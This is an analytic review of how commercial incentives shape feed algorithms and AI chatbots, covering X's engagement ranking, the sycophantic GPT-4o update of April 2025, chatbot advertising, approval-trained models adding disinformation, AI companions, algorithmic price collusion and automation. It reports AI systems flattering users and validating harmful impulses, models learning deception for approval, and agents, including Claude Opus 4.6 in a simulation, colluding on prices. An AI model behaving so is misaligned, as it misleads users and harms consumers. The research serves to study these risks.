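The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger followed a bell curve, the average selected tweet would be angrier than about 68 per cent of those in the chronological feed. Among political tweets the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. The selected tweets were also more hostile towards political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and readers felt worse about their opponents after reading them, by 0.17. But readers also felt happier after reading them, by 0.12.

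The researchers also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter. Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations.

The second result counts against the claim that engagement ranking gives people a feed they don't want, but it is only weak evidence that the ranking serves them well. Twitter's algorithm estimated ten kinds of engagement for every tweet, yet by users' own account it did barely better than sorting posts by time, which requires no knowledge of the user. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the algorithm than without it, but that extra time is a poor guide to how much more they wanted what they saw.

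Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten or so tweets, out of roughly twenty in the study, that the person said they most wanted. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. People who get the posts they ask for may therefore see fewer posts from their opponents and just as much abuse of them. A variant that chose the less hostile tweet when two were equally wanted avoided most of this, at least in a pool of twenty.

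### Values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American X users in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature. A browser extension collected each person's "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts they follow, and their "For You" feed. A language model trained on human judgments labelled the values each post expressed. The team used these labels to work out which values made a followed account's post more likely to reach "For You".

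They compared these results with each user's own ranking of the values, using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order). Posts from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, at +0.302. The values that the algorithm amplified correlated at −0.150 with users' own, so its selection pushed weakly in the wrong direction. A typical "For You" feed doesn't necessarily contradict its user's values, though, because the algorithm was selecting from posts that already matched them fairly well. It gave more prominence to posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and less to posts about caring and dependability.

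| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts that users liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Posts that users reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Posts that users replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

Replies could explain the mismatch, because people reply partly to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the engagement the researchers recorded, but X's published weights had at one time counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. At that maximum weight, if all other engagement had been likes, replies would have contributed about twice as much to the scores as likes did. Epstein and colleagues describe a possible loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to and are therefore shown more such posts.

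The evidence for that loop is thin. The researchers recorded 961 acts of engagement from 149 people, so 6.8 per cent would be about 65 replies, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the table shows the opposite for likes and reposts. The evidence for the mismatch itself is stronger for Democrats than for Republicans. In a preregistered replication, it was −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans.

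A person's values are also an imperfect guide to what they want to read. Someone who cares deeply about nature may want to see posts about a company that is destroying it, even upbeat ones from the company's own press office. Milli and colleagues' question about particular tweets comes closer to measuring what people want in their feeds.

### Are the stated preferences the real ones?

Defenders of engagement ranking can argue that when people are asked what they want to read, they describe the reader they would like to be. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) offers some support for this. Its young adult participants readily distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts that an ideal feed should favour, but their answers partly reflected concerns about what other people ought to see, which is closer to a civic opinion than a personal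 want.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people would still endorse their ideals after reading one article chosen to match them. The researchers trained one model to predict which news articles a person actually wanted to read, and another to predict which ones the person would ideally want to read. In a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people, the two models chose different articles for 2,504 of the participants who received a recommendation from either model.

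| | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone read the article whether or not they had chosen it, so the ratings don't come only from people who wanted to read it. People found the ideal article less fun but thought it had done them more good. Their reports of feeling better off after an article on personal finance may be a little idealised, and the difference in willingness to return was small and hypothetical. Still, the experiment makes it hard to dismiss stated preferences as ones people hold only until they read the article, though it doesn't show that enjoyment should count for less.

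Twitter's users can hardly have been idealising themselves in all their answers, since they said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall. Only its political tweets fell short. Some users may have been embarrassed to admit that they like political fights, but the feed built from their answers kept the attacks on their opponents, which would be odd if they were trying to look high-minded.

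### Don't users come back?

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user returns to a service as long as the net benefit isn't negative. People's voluntary, daily use of these services therefore shows only that a feed is better for them than no feed. The feed they use could still be much worse for them than a different one.

Companies also have reasons to consider more than immediate clicks. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by engagement*, argues that the most immediately appealing content is often the most disappointing, and that low-quality posts usually make people less likely to stay with a service. Platforms therefore add measures of quality to their ranking formulas. Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, an interview with the researcher Jonathan Stray about a workshop with industry experts, argues that ranking by engagement is good for long-term retention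 and isn't universally bad for users. According to Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many companies rank posts using predictions of how users would answer survey questions about them, and that this can improve retention.

So companies no longer maximise clicks alone. Reducing clickbait serves both the company's interest in keeping customers and the customers' own interest. Cunningham finds that these interests diverge for what he calls sensitive content, which includes abuse, hate speech and extreme partisanship. Removing it often makes people *less* likely to stay, and he adds that users often prefer to have it. If he is right about users' preferences, readers want much of the divisive content they see, and the case against it has to rest on harm to other people. His evidence and the Twitter audit can both be correct, since a minority who love political fights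 could raise retention considerably even if the average user would prefer fewer of them.

The use of surveys does not refute the audit's findings, because Milli and colleagues measured the feed Twitter was actually running, including any corrections it already made for quality or survey answers. They note that survey answers are far scarcer than clicks, so engagement still dominates. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's expert report *Long-Term User Value* (2025) concludes that maximising predicted short-term engagement does not typically promote long-term value, and that companies should have to support claims about value with what users explicitly say they want. When Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people set the weights on different values, the resulting feeds were very different from those engagement ranking had given them.

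### Beyond one network

Both audits studied American users of X (formerly Twitter), which is unusually political and argumentative, and the second took place just before a presidential election. A video service that ranks mainly by viewing time has no direct equivalent of the angry reply, although it could still promote videos that people keep watching but wish they hadn't. Milli and colleagues mention research on Facebook in which engagement ranking increased exposure to people of the user's own race or religion, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. They found the reverse for political sides on Twitter. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on how people felt about their political opponents over weeks or months, so the reactions to single tweets may fade.

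The best-supported finding is limited to Twitter in early 2023. Its ranking favoured angry and hostile posts more than users' choice of accounts would explain, and users did not want the political posts it picked. The negative correlation with values supports this finding well for Democrats on X, but only weakly for anyone else. Neither study shows that users would be happier overall with a feed sorted by time.

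X has since changed its formula. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded to the study by Epstein and colleagues in a post that 404 Media quoted in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier wrote that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that the company had known angry replies led to people seeing more ragebait. A month earlier, X had given predicted replies to friends' posts what Bier called a 15x boost, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. JOPR reads the code as adding 15 to the usual weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large.

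In the example with three posts, this change raises the score of the friend's photo from 0.25 to 0.55, which puts it above the insult. Bier gave no data for the size of the improvement, but his account is better evidence for the researchers' suspicion about replies than their own 65 or so observations. His account also means that X could act on the problem by changing one number, without waiting for its rivals.

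## Are chatbots subject to the same pressure?

A chatbot writes its own answers, so a ranking formula can't fill its replies with the most provocative insults from strangers. But its developer must still decide which answers count as good, and some of the easiest evidence to collect is the kind that X uses, such as which buttons people press and whether they come back.

### How a commercial signal gets into a model

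OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers first train a model that has learned to predict text on examples of ideal responses. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

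Whether a chatbot flatters its users depends heavily on how much weight their approval gets relative to quality. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a poor business plan. A frank reply scores 8 for quality and 4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. (These numbers are made up, since OpenAI does not publish its weights.) If approval counts for 20 per cent of the total, the frank reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.6. At 40 per cent it scores lower, by 6.4 to 7.2. The flattering reply comes out ahead once approval counts for more than about 29 per cent, and the weight can pass that point without anyone at the company wanting flattery.

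Commercial signals can also enter after training. Before a release, OpenAI gives the new model to a small share of users and looks at how they rate it, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use it. A company that judges such tests by retention, the share of users who come back, will tend to release the version that brings the most users back. That version may be more useful, or it may be moreish in the sense of Kleinberg and colleagues' model of feeds.

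### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that then powered ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update made better use of fresh data and of what ChatGPT remembers about each user. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

The new version was sycophantic, which in AI research means that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them and, according to OpenAI, also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Each of the changes had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the sycophancy.

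Engineers then tested the combined model too. It did well on the standard evaluations of skills and behaviour, but none of them measured sycophancy. The users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers, a decision it later called wrong.

The test on users could hardly have settled the matter, because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward signal also used. If those ratings push a model towards flattery, a trial that counts them will make the flattery look like an improvement. The company needed a measure that didn't depend on users' approval to expose the problem, and its testers' unease was the closest it had.

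By Sunday 27 April OpenAI realised something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would test for sycophancy before launches and block a release over bad behaviour even if user ratings were good.

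In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this was mainly a failure of direct alignment. OpenAI's published guidelines ruled out flattery, and the company withdrew the update within days, once it understood what it had released. It did this without a law or an agreement among rivals, which counts against the idea that competition always forces a company to keep whatever users reward. But the flattery was crude enough that many people noticed and complained. Milder flattery that users enjoy would produce good ratings and few complaints, and a company that had promised to weigh long-term satisfaction might still miss it.

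ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time. Users' approval was enough to cause the problem.

### Do people reward flattery in general?

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that chatbots are subject to the same pressure. People say they want a factually correct AI, but when rating answers they tend to favour those that agree with what they already believe. Paying trained raters doesn't solve this, because raters who lack the expertise to check an answer judge it by its fluency, confidence and length. Kazeev and Phan therefore want developers to measure accuracy by something other than approval, such as how well a model's forecasts match what happens.

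Later measurements suggest that flattery is common among chatbots and that the GPT-4o update was an extreme case. In October 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University reported that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In their experiments, 1,604 participants received advice about personal conflicts. Those who got flattering advice became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated the advice as better and were more willing to use the model again. Developers have since replaced the models in that comparison, so the 50 per cent figure may not hold for the newest ones. Users' preference for flattering advice is likely to change more slowly. If people return to models that flatter them, those models will do better on both ratings and retention.

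Developers do resist this pressure. Kazeev and Phan observe that what progress there has been on honesty has gone against the preference signal, so companies have accepted some loss of approval to get it. They also see a danger in rewarding good outcomes instead, because a model might learn that exaggerating a treatment's benefits makes patients more likely to take it, and start lying to people for their own good.

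### Advertising arrives

Advertising changes how much a long conversation is worth to a chatbot company. Suppose each message costs the company 1 cent to answer. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $15 after costs if they send 500 messages, but only $10 if they send 1,000. A free user whose messages each earn 2 cents from advertisers brings in $5 after costs at 500 messages and $10 at 1,000. A company that relies on subscriptions needs users to renew, and may flatter them for that reason, but it doesn't directly profit when they send more messages.

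Most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, put Plus and Pro subscribers at a reported 35 million in October 2025, about 4 per cent of the 800 million weekly users. On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads to logged-in American adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). More than 600 advertisers had joined within about six weeks, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads hit 100m in six weeks*. By August the company had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced 31 more countries. The more expensive plans still had no ads.

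At the end of that month, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported tens of thousands of advertisers and revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. This rate projects recent sales over a full year, so one of the biggest shopping days inflates it. Even at $3 billion, advertising would bring in less than $3 a year for each of ChatGPT's more than a billion weekly users, while a Go subscription costs $8 a month in the United States.

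OpenAI states that ads are always labelled and separate from ChatGPT's answers, and that advertising does not influence those answers. It also says its measures of users' trust have remained strong, but it has not published them. If the separation holds, it prevents the most obvious abuse, which is advertisers paying for ChatGPT to recommend their products. OpenAI would still benefit from more conversations, particularly about things to buy, and that incentive could affect which versions of ChatGPT it keeps after testing.

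The incentive still differs from that of a social network. Most ChatGPT ad campaigns now use bidding tied to clicks or to results such as purchases. Someone who asks about running shoes, clicks an ad and leaves within two minutes is therefore worth more to the company than someone who chats all evening without clicking an ad. This rewards shopping more than time spent, so a simple comparison with social media feeds probably exaggerates the pressure to keep people talking.

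### What happens when models compete for an audience?

The firms that build chatbots aren't the only ones with something to gain from tuning them. Sellers, politicians and influencers can adapt a model to win over their own audiences. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each of which has about 8 billion adjustable values. (Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, has become a nickname for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.)

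The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. The instructions for all three tasks required the model to stay faithful to its source. For each source, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred and explained why.

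El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred, and discards the other. Text feedback also trains the model to predict the audience's comments, which may help it learn what made a version appealing. Each round of training used 1,024 sources, and El and Zou tested the results on another 1,024.

Against its untrained self, a trained model won between 50.1 and 57.5 per cent of the simulated audience's choices. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems, with these results:

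| Share of messages flagged (%) | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
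| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Eighteen of the twenty results are higher with training than without it. The most alarming number in El and Zou's summary is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media. This is the increase in Qwen's rate from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The same training cut Llama's rate from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. The two models' rates started far apart and ended close together, which doesn't look much like a general rise in disinformation.

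The summary also says that a 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods, rejection fine-tuning for the gain and text feedback for the rise. The rise is also very uncertain. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches for deception three times. It flagged 1.76, 2.54 and 2.54 per cent of the untrained model's pitches, and 2.73, 2.54 and 2.54 per cent of the trained model's. Most of the difference comes from the single reading of 1.76 per cent.

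"Disinformation" here means only that GPT-4o found numbers that were not in the source, whether or not they were true. One trained model made a real error, reporting 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave at least 78, but a correct figure from the model's general knowledge would also have counted. The test for populism checked for charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which an honest candidate might use.

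To test whether real people would respond as the simulated ones had, El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches by Llama, one from before training with text feedback and one from after. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. The significance test somewhat overstates the certainty, because it treated all 925 choices as independent although each person made about two dozen. The experiment shows that the gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, but not whether deception contributed to it. Deception can't have been the main cause, because training added misrepresentation to only about 0.3 per cent of pitches, far too few to account for a gain of six percentage points, so the model must mostly have learned to write better pitches.

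The simulated audience also had less information than a real one. Shoppers saw the pitches but not the product descriptions, so they could not notice an invented detail. They never received the products either, so they could not return a misdescribed one or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication. The two personas printed as examples are fictional characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, populism and misrepresentation rose again, by 19.3 and 18.0 per cent on average. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and on social media it rose by 9.2 per cent, compared with 71.1 per cent with the first audience.

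So the rise in populist language is the most robust of these results, and the rise in disinformation depends heavily on the model and the audience. The experiment also involved less competition than its title suggests, because the model learned from choices between two of its own drafts, as it would if a monopolist were training it to please customers. The experiment tested the effect of optimising for approval, and that effect was mostly small.

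Developers can limit what their customers do with a model. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini in the same way through OpenAI's service, the company's system rejected the election task as unsafe but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

### Companions

The pressure to hold people's attention should be strongest in products that sell companionship. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, friends or romantic partners. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. Participants answered six questions about their well-being, including life satisfaction and loneliness, and 237 also shared their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages in total.

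Only 11.8 per cent named companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51 per cent described their favourite chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". The researchers measured intensity of use by combining time spent, emotional attachment and the place of chatbots in people's daily routine. Overall, people who used chatbots more intensely reported higher well-being. Among people who used them equally intensely, those who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than the rest, by about as much as single people differed from people in relationships.

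Zhang and colleagues report that the gap was wider among intensive users. For people with other main purposes, well-being rose by 0.30 for each unit of intensity. For companionship users the slope was about zero (0.30 − 0.31), so heavy users were no worse off than light ones but lacked the advantage associated with heavy use in everyone else. More worryingly, companionship users who disclosed more about themselves to the chatbot reported lower well-being, with a slope of −0.30 (0.08 − 0.38). Neither pattern was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots instead of their stated main purpose.

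A survey taken at one moment can't show which came first. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, chatbots may make people lonely, or something else may cause both. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. When the researchers accounted for these ties and left out intensity, the gap in well-being was less than half as large. The headline of Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), suggests a causal effect that the study could not test.

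*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and those who did tended to become lonelier. Following the same people over time makes the evidence a little stronger, but this wasn't an experiment, because people chose whether to use a chatbot.

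Experiments have produced mixed results on whether AI companions reduce loneliness. A team led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia assigned nearly 300 first-year students to text with another student, talk to a supportive AI companion or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only those who had texted a person felt less lonely, according to a blog post about the study, SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026). The companion did no better than the journal, but it did no measurable harm. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, reports that companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as contact with another person. Both results could be right if a conversation with a chatbot brings relief that doesn't accumulate over weeks.

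An experiment on general-purpose assistants complicates the commercial explanation. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from more than thirty AI assistants, either for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. Two weeks without AI increased in-person contact and reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group, a small effect. Working hours stayed about the same, and mood and broader well-being did not change significantly. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks later, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

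About 84 per cent of these participants used ChatGPT mostly to get things done, and some of those who gave it up said they had started asking friends, relatives and colleagues the questions they used to ask ChatGPT. That would explain the loneliness without any flattery or design to hold attention. An honest, non-profit assistant that answered questions equally well would presumably displace the same conversations, so better reward signals wouldn't help with this. The lost conversations are also an externality, because the colleagues people stop asking lose some company too.

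### Does the market also reward honesty?

A firm that pays for a model to write software or check contracts loses money when the model is wrong, and it can switch to another supplier. Such customers should make accuracy profitable for suppliers. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model changes often, which shows that business customers do switch. But they may switch for lower prices or new abilities, and there is little direct evidence that they punish unreliability.

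The argument is most convincing where users discover mistakes quickly, as when a program crashes. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister has no such check on the answer. The convex hull result has the same limitation, since it protects only users who can judge the models. Customers may also want something other than honesty. Kazeev and Phan note that people will stop using an assistant that scolds them for requesting a sales pitch, and they see a workable compromise in a model that writes the pitch but refuses to invent a testimonial.

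Evidence from politics counts against a simple parallel with social media. An analysis by John Burn-Murdoch in the *Financial Times* in March 2026 suggests that chatbots pull people's political views towards the centre. A chatbot that mainly flattered its users would tend to confirm partisans in their existing views, so something else seems to outweigh flattery in political conversations, perhaps training for accuracy or companies' fear of offending half their customers. If the cause is fear of offending customers, the profit motive would itself be moderating opinion.

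The political centre isn't always right, though, and if a billion people hear similar answers, some useful disagreement may disappear. Campaigns can also use the technology behind chatbots to write their messages. In El and Zou's simulations, the speeches that won over more voters also contained more populist language, in both models and with both audiences.

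## What happens when rival firms all use AI to raise their own profits?

Unlike El and Zou's simulated sellers and candidates, real firms often have to react to a rival's AI, because their profits depend on what competitors charge and how much money customers have. AI may help competing shops escape the social dilemma that keeps their prices low. It may also create a new one, in which every firm uses AI to replace workers whose wages pay for other firms' products. Having more competitors makes high prices harder to sustain but increases the pressure to replace workers.

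### How programs learn to keep prices high

Competition law forbids rivals to agree on prices, but a shop may generally watch its rival's prices and respond to them. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues tested whether simple learning programs would arrive at high prices in this way, without any agreement or any instruction to cooperate. The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each program kept a table with a row for every pair of prices that the two firms might have charged in the last round. The row held an estimate of the long-run profit from each price the program could charge now. After every round, the program updated the estimate for the price it had just tried:

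new estimate = (1 − r) × old estimate + r × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next round)

The learning rate r determines how much a single round counts. A program usually charged the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random, which it did less often over time.

Each unit cost 1 to make. Firms that looked only at the current round's profit would both charge about 1.47, while a cartel would charge about 1.92. With only those two prices available, Calvano's demand formula gives a firm these profits per round:

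| | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Firm charges 1.92 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

A firm that undercuts a rival charging 1.92 earns 0.37 instead of 0.34 for one round. If the rival then charges 1.47 for just one round, the undercutter earns 0.22 in that round instead of 0.34, losing more than three times what it gained. So two programs that have learned to punish price cuts can keep their prices high.

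The programs did learn this, and their profits typically ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next round, and both prices then climbed back over several rounds. A simple failure to find the competitive price would not explain this reaction. The effect weakened with more sellers. In the main setting, profits were about 85 per cent of the way to the cartel level with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

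The main objection is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. A shop that changed its price every hour would take more than 20 years to complete 200,000 rounds. Firms could train their programs in a simulation first, but a program that has learned to cooperate with one program may not cooperate with another. The result also depends on how the programs are designed. The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that programs reached much more competitive prices if, after each round, they also calculated what they would have earned at other prices.

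### Petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public database and pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and three other economists did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Because a station might buy the software when its margins are already changing, the economists used adoption across the station's whole brand to separate the software's effect from the station's own circumstances.

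They looked most closely at areas with two competing stations. Margins did not change when only one station adopted the software, but when both did, margins rose by 28 per cent, according to the 2020 version of the study. The increase began only about a year after both had adopted, which would make sense if the programs had to learn how to respond to each other. Margins did not rise at stations without nearby competitors, which counts against the innocent explanation that the software just predicts demand better.

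Still, the study relies on guesses about who adopted the software and when, and nobody could inspect the programs. The margin is the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost, so a 28 per cent increase in it raises the pump price by much less than 28 per cent.

### Language models as sellers

Language models are already trained before they start setting prices, which weakens the objection about slow learning. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a market much like Calvano's, told them to seek long-run profit and let them read past prices and their own notes. Within 300 rounds, the agents were charging more than the competitive price. When the prompt reminded them that lower prices bring more sales, they charged less, but still more than the competitive price. In their notes, the agents wrote about avoiding price wars.

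AI models may settle on the same price easily because their answers tend to be similar. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. When rewarded for matching an unseen partner, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 72 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for two people. Different models matched less often than copies of one model, but more often than people.

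However, a model gains nothing by naming a different city from the others, whereas a seller can gain by undercutting a high price. Ballestero and colleagues' experiment shows that models could find a common price without talking, but not that they would stick to it. A January 2026 working paper by Jussi Keppo and colleagues suggests that they often wouldn't. In its experiments, language models kept prices high when they were alike, but much less so when some were more patient or had better data than others, or when there were more competitors.

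Other experiments let the sellers talk. Kushal Agrawal and colleagues reported in 2025 that models selling in a simulated auction colluded more when they could message one another. In February 2026 the company Andon Labs described a simulation in which several models ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to its three competitors and persuaded them to charge the same prices. This was an ordinary cartel, with a written record that a prosecutor could read. The kind of tacit cooperation Calvano found leaves no such record, and a law against agreements may not cover it. According to Ballestero and colleagues, a US Justice Department official has told companies to check whether their AI tools help them coordinate with competitors.

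The experiments establish fairly well that AI sellers can keep prices high without an agreement when the sellers are few and similar. Evidence that this happens outside the laboratory comes largely from German petrol stations, where rivals can see each other's prices unusually easily.

### The layoff trap

High prices help firms at their customers' expense, but *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a case in which firms that pursue profit end up earning less.

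Their model has N identical firms in one sector. Every task starts with one worker, and each firm chooses what share of its tasks to automate. An automated task saves s, the wage minus the cost of AI. The displaced worker recovers part of the lost wage, through a new job or benefits, and used to spend part of their income on the sector's products. Each automated task therefore removes some spending from the sector, ℓ:

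ℓ = share of income spent in the sector × share of the wage not recovered × wage

Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so each further task costs more to hand over to AI. If a firm automates a share a of its tasks, this integration cost is ka²/2 per task, where k measures how quickly the difficulty rises. The firms sell equal quantities at the same price, so they share any fall in spending equally. Compared with a world without automation, a firm's profit per task changes by

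s × a − ℓ × (average share automated across all firms) − ka²/2

A firm makes up only 1/N of that average. When it automates slightly more, it gains s, pays ka in integration costs and loses just ℓ/N in sales, while its rivals bear the rest of the loss. It stops when these balance, so each firm automates

a = (s − ℓ/N)/k

Firms that decided together would count the whole of ℓ and would automate

a = (s − ℓ)/k

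The difference is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. (Both shares have to lie between 0 and 1, so a result outside that range means no automation or full automation.)

Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3 per task, so s is 0.7. Workers spend half their income in the sector and fail to recover 70 per cent of a lost wage, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. With k = 1 and five firms, each firm automates 0.7 − 0.07 = 63 per cent of its tasks. Together they would have chosen 0.7 − 0.35 = 35 per cent. Each firm's profit gain per task depends on its own choice and on what the other four do:

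| | Other four automate 35% | Other four automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm automates 35% | 0.061 | −0.017 |
| Firm automates 63% | 0.100 | 0.022 |

Automating 63 per cent earns the firm an extra 0.039 whatever the others do, so all five do it, and each ends up with 0.022 instead of 0.061. They can foresee this perfectly well and still have no reason to hold back. More competitors make it worse:

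| Number of firms | Share automated | Profit gain per task | Workers' remaining income per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 53% | 0.046 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.022 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 68% | 0.006 | 0.52 |
| Unlimited | 70% | 0 | 0.51 |

A monopolist automates the efficient amount by this standard, because it bears the full loss of sales caused by its layoffs. With very many firms, competition eliminates the owners' entire gain from automation.

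#### Who gains from the lost sales?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the excess automation a deadweight loss, or pure waste, because owners and workers are both worse off than if all firms had held back. But this comparison leaves out the people who buy the products. In the basic model, firms always make and sell the same quantity, so prices fall when spending falls.

In the example with five firms, the price of each unit is about 0.10 lower at 63 per cent automation than at 35 per cent. Owners lose 0.04 per task and workers lose 0.20 in wages, while buyers gain 0.10. Buyers gain more than owners lose, but total surplus still falls by about 0.14 because displaced workers lose wages that nothing replaces. A retired customer who lives off savings would be better off with the extra automation, so joint restraint isn't a Pareto improvement when everyone is counted. Owners who jointly limited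 automation would be keeping prices up, much like the petrol stations.

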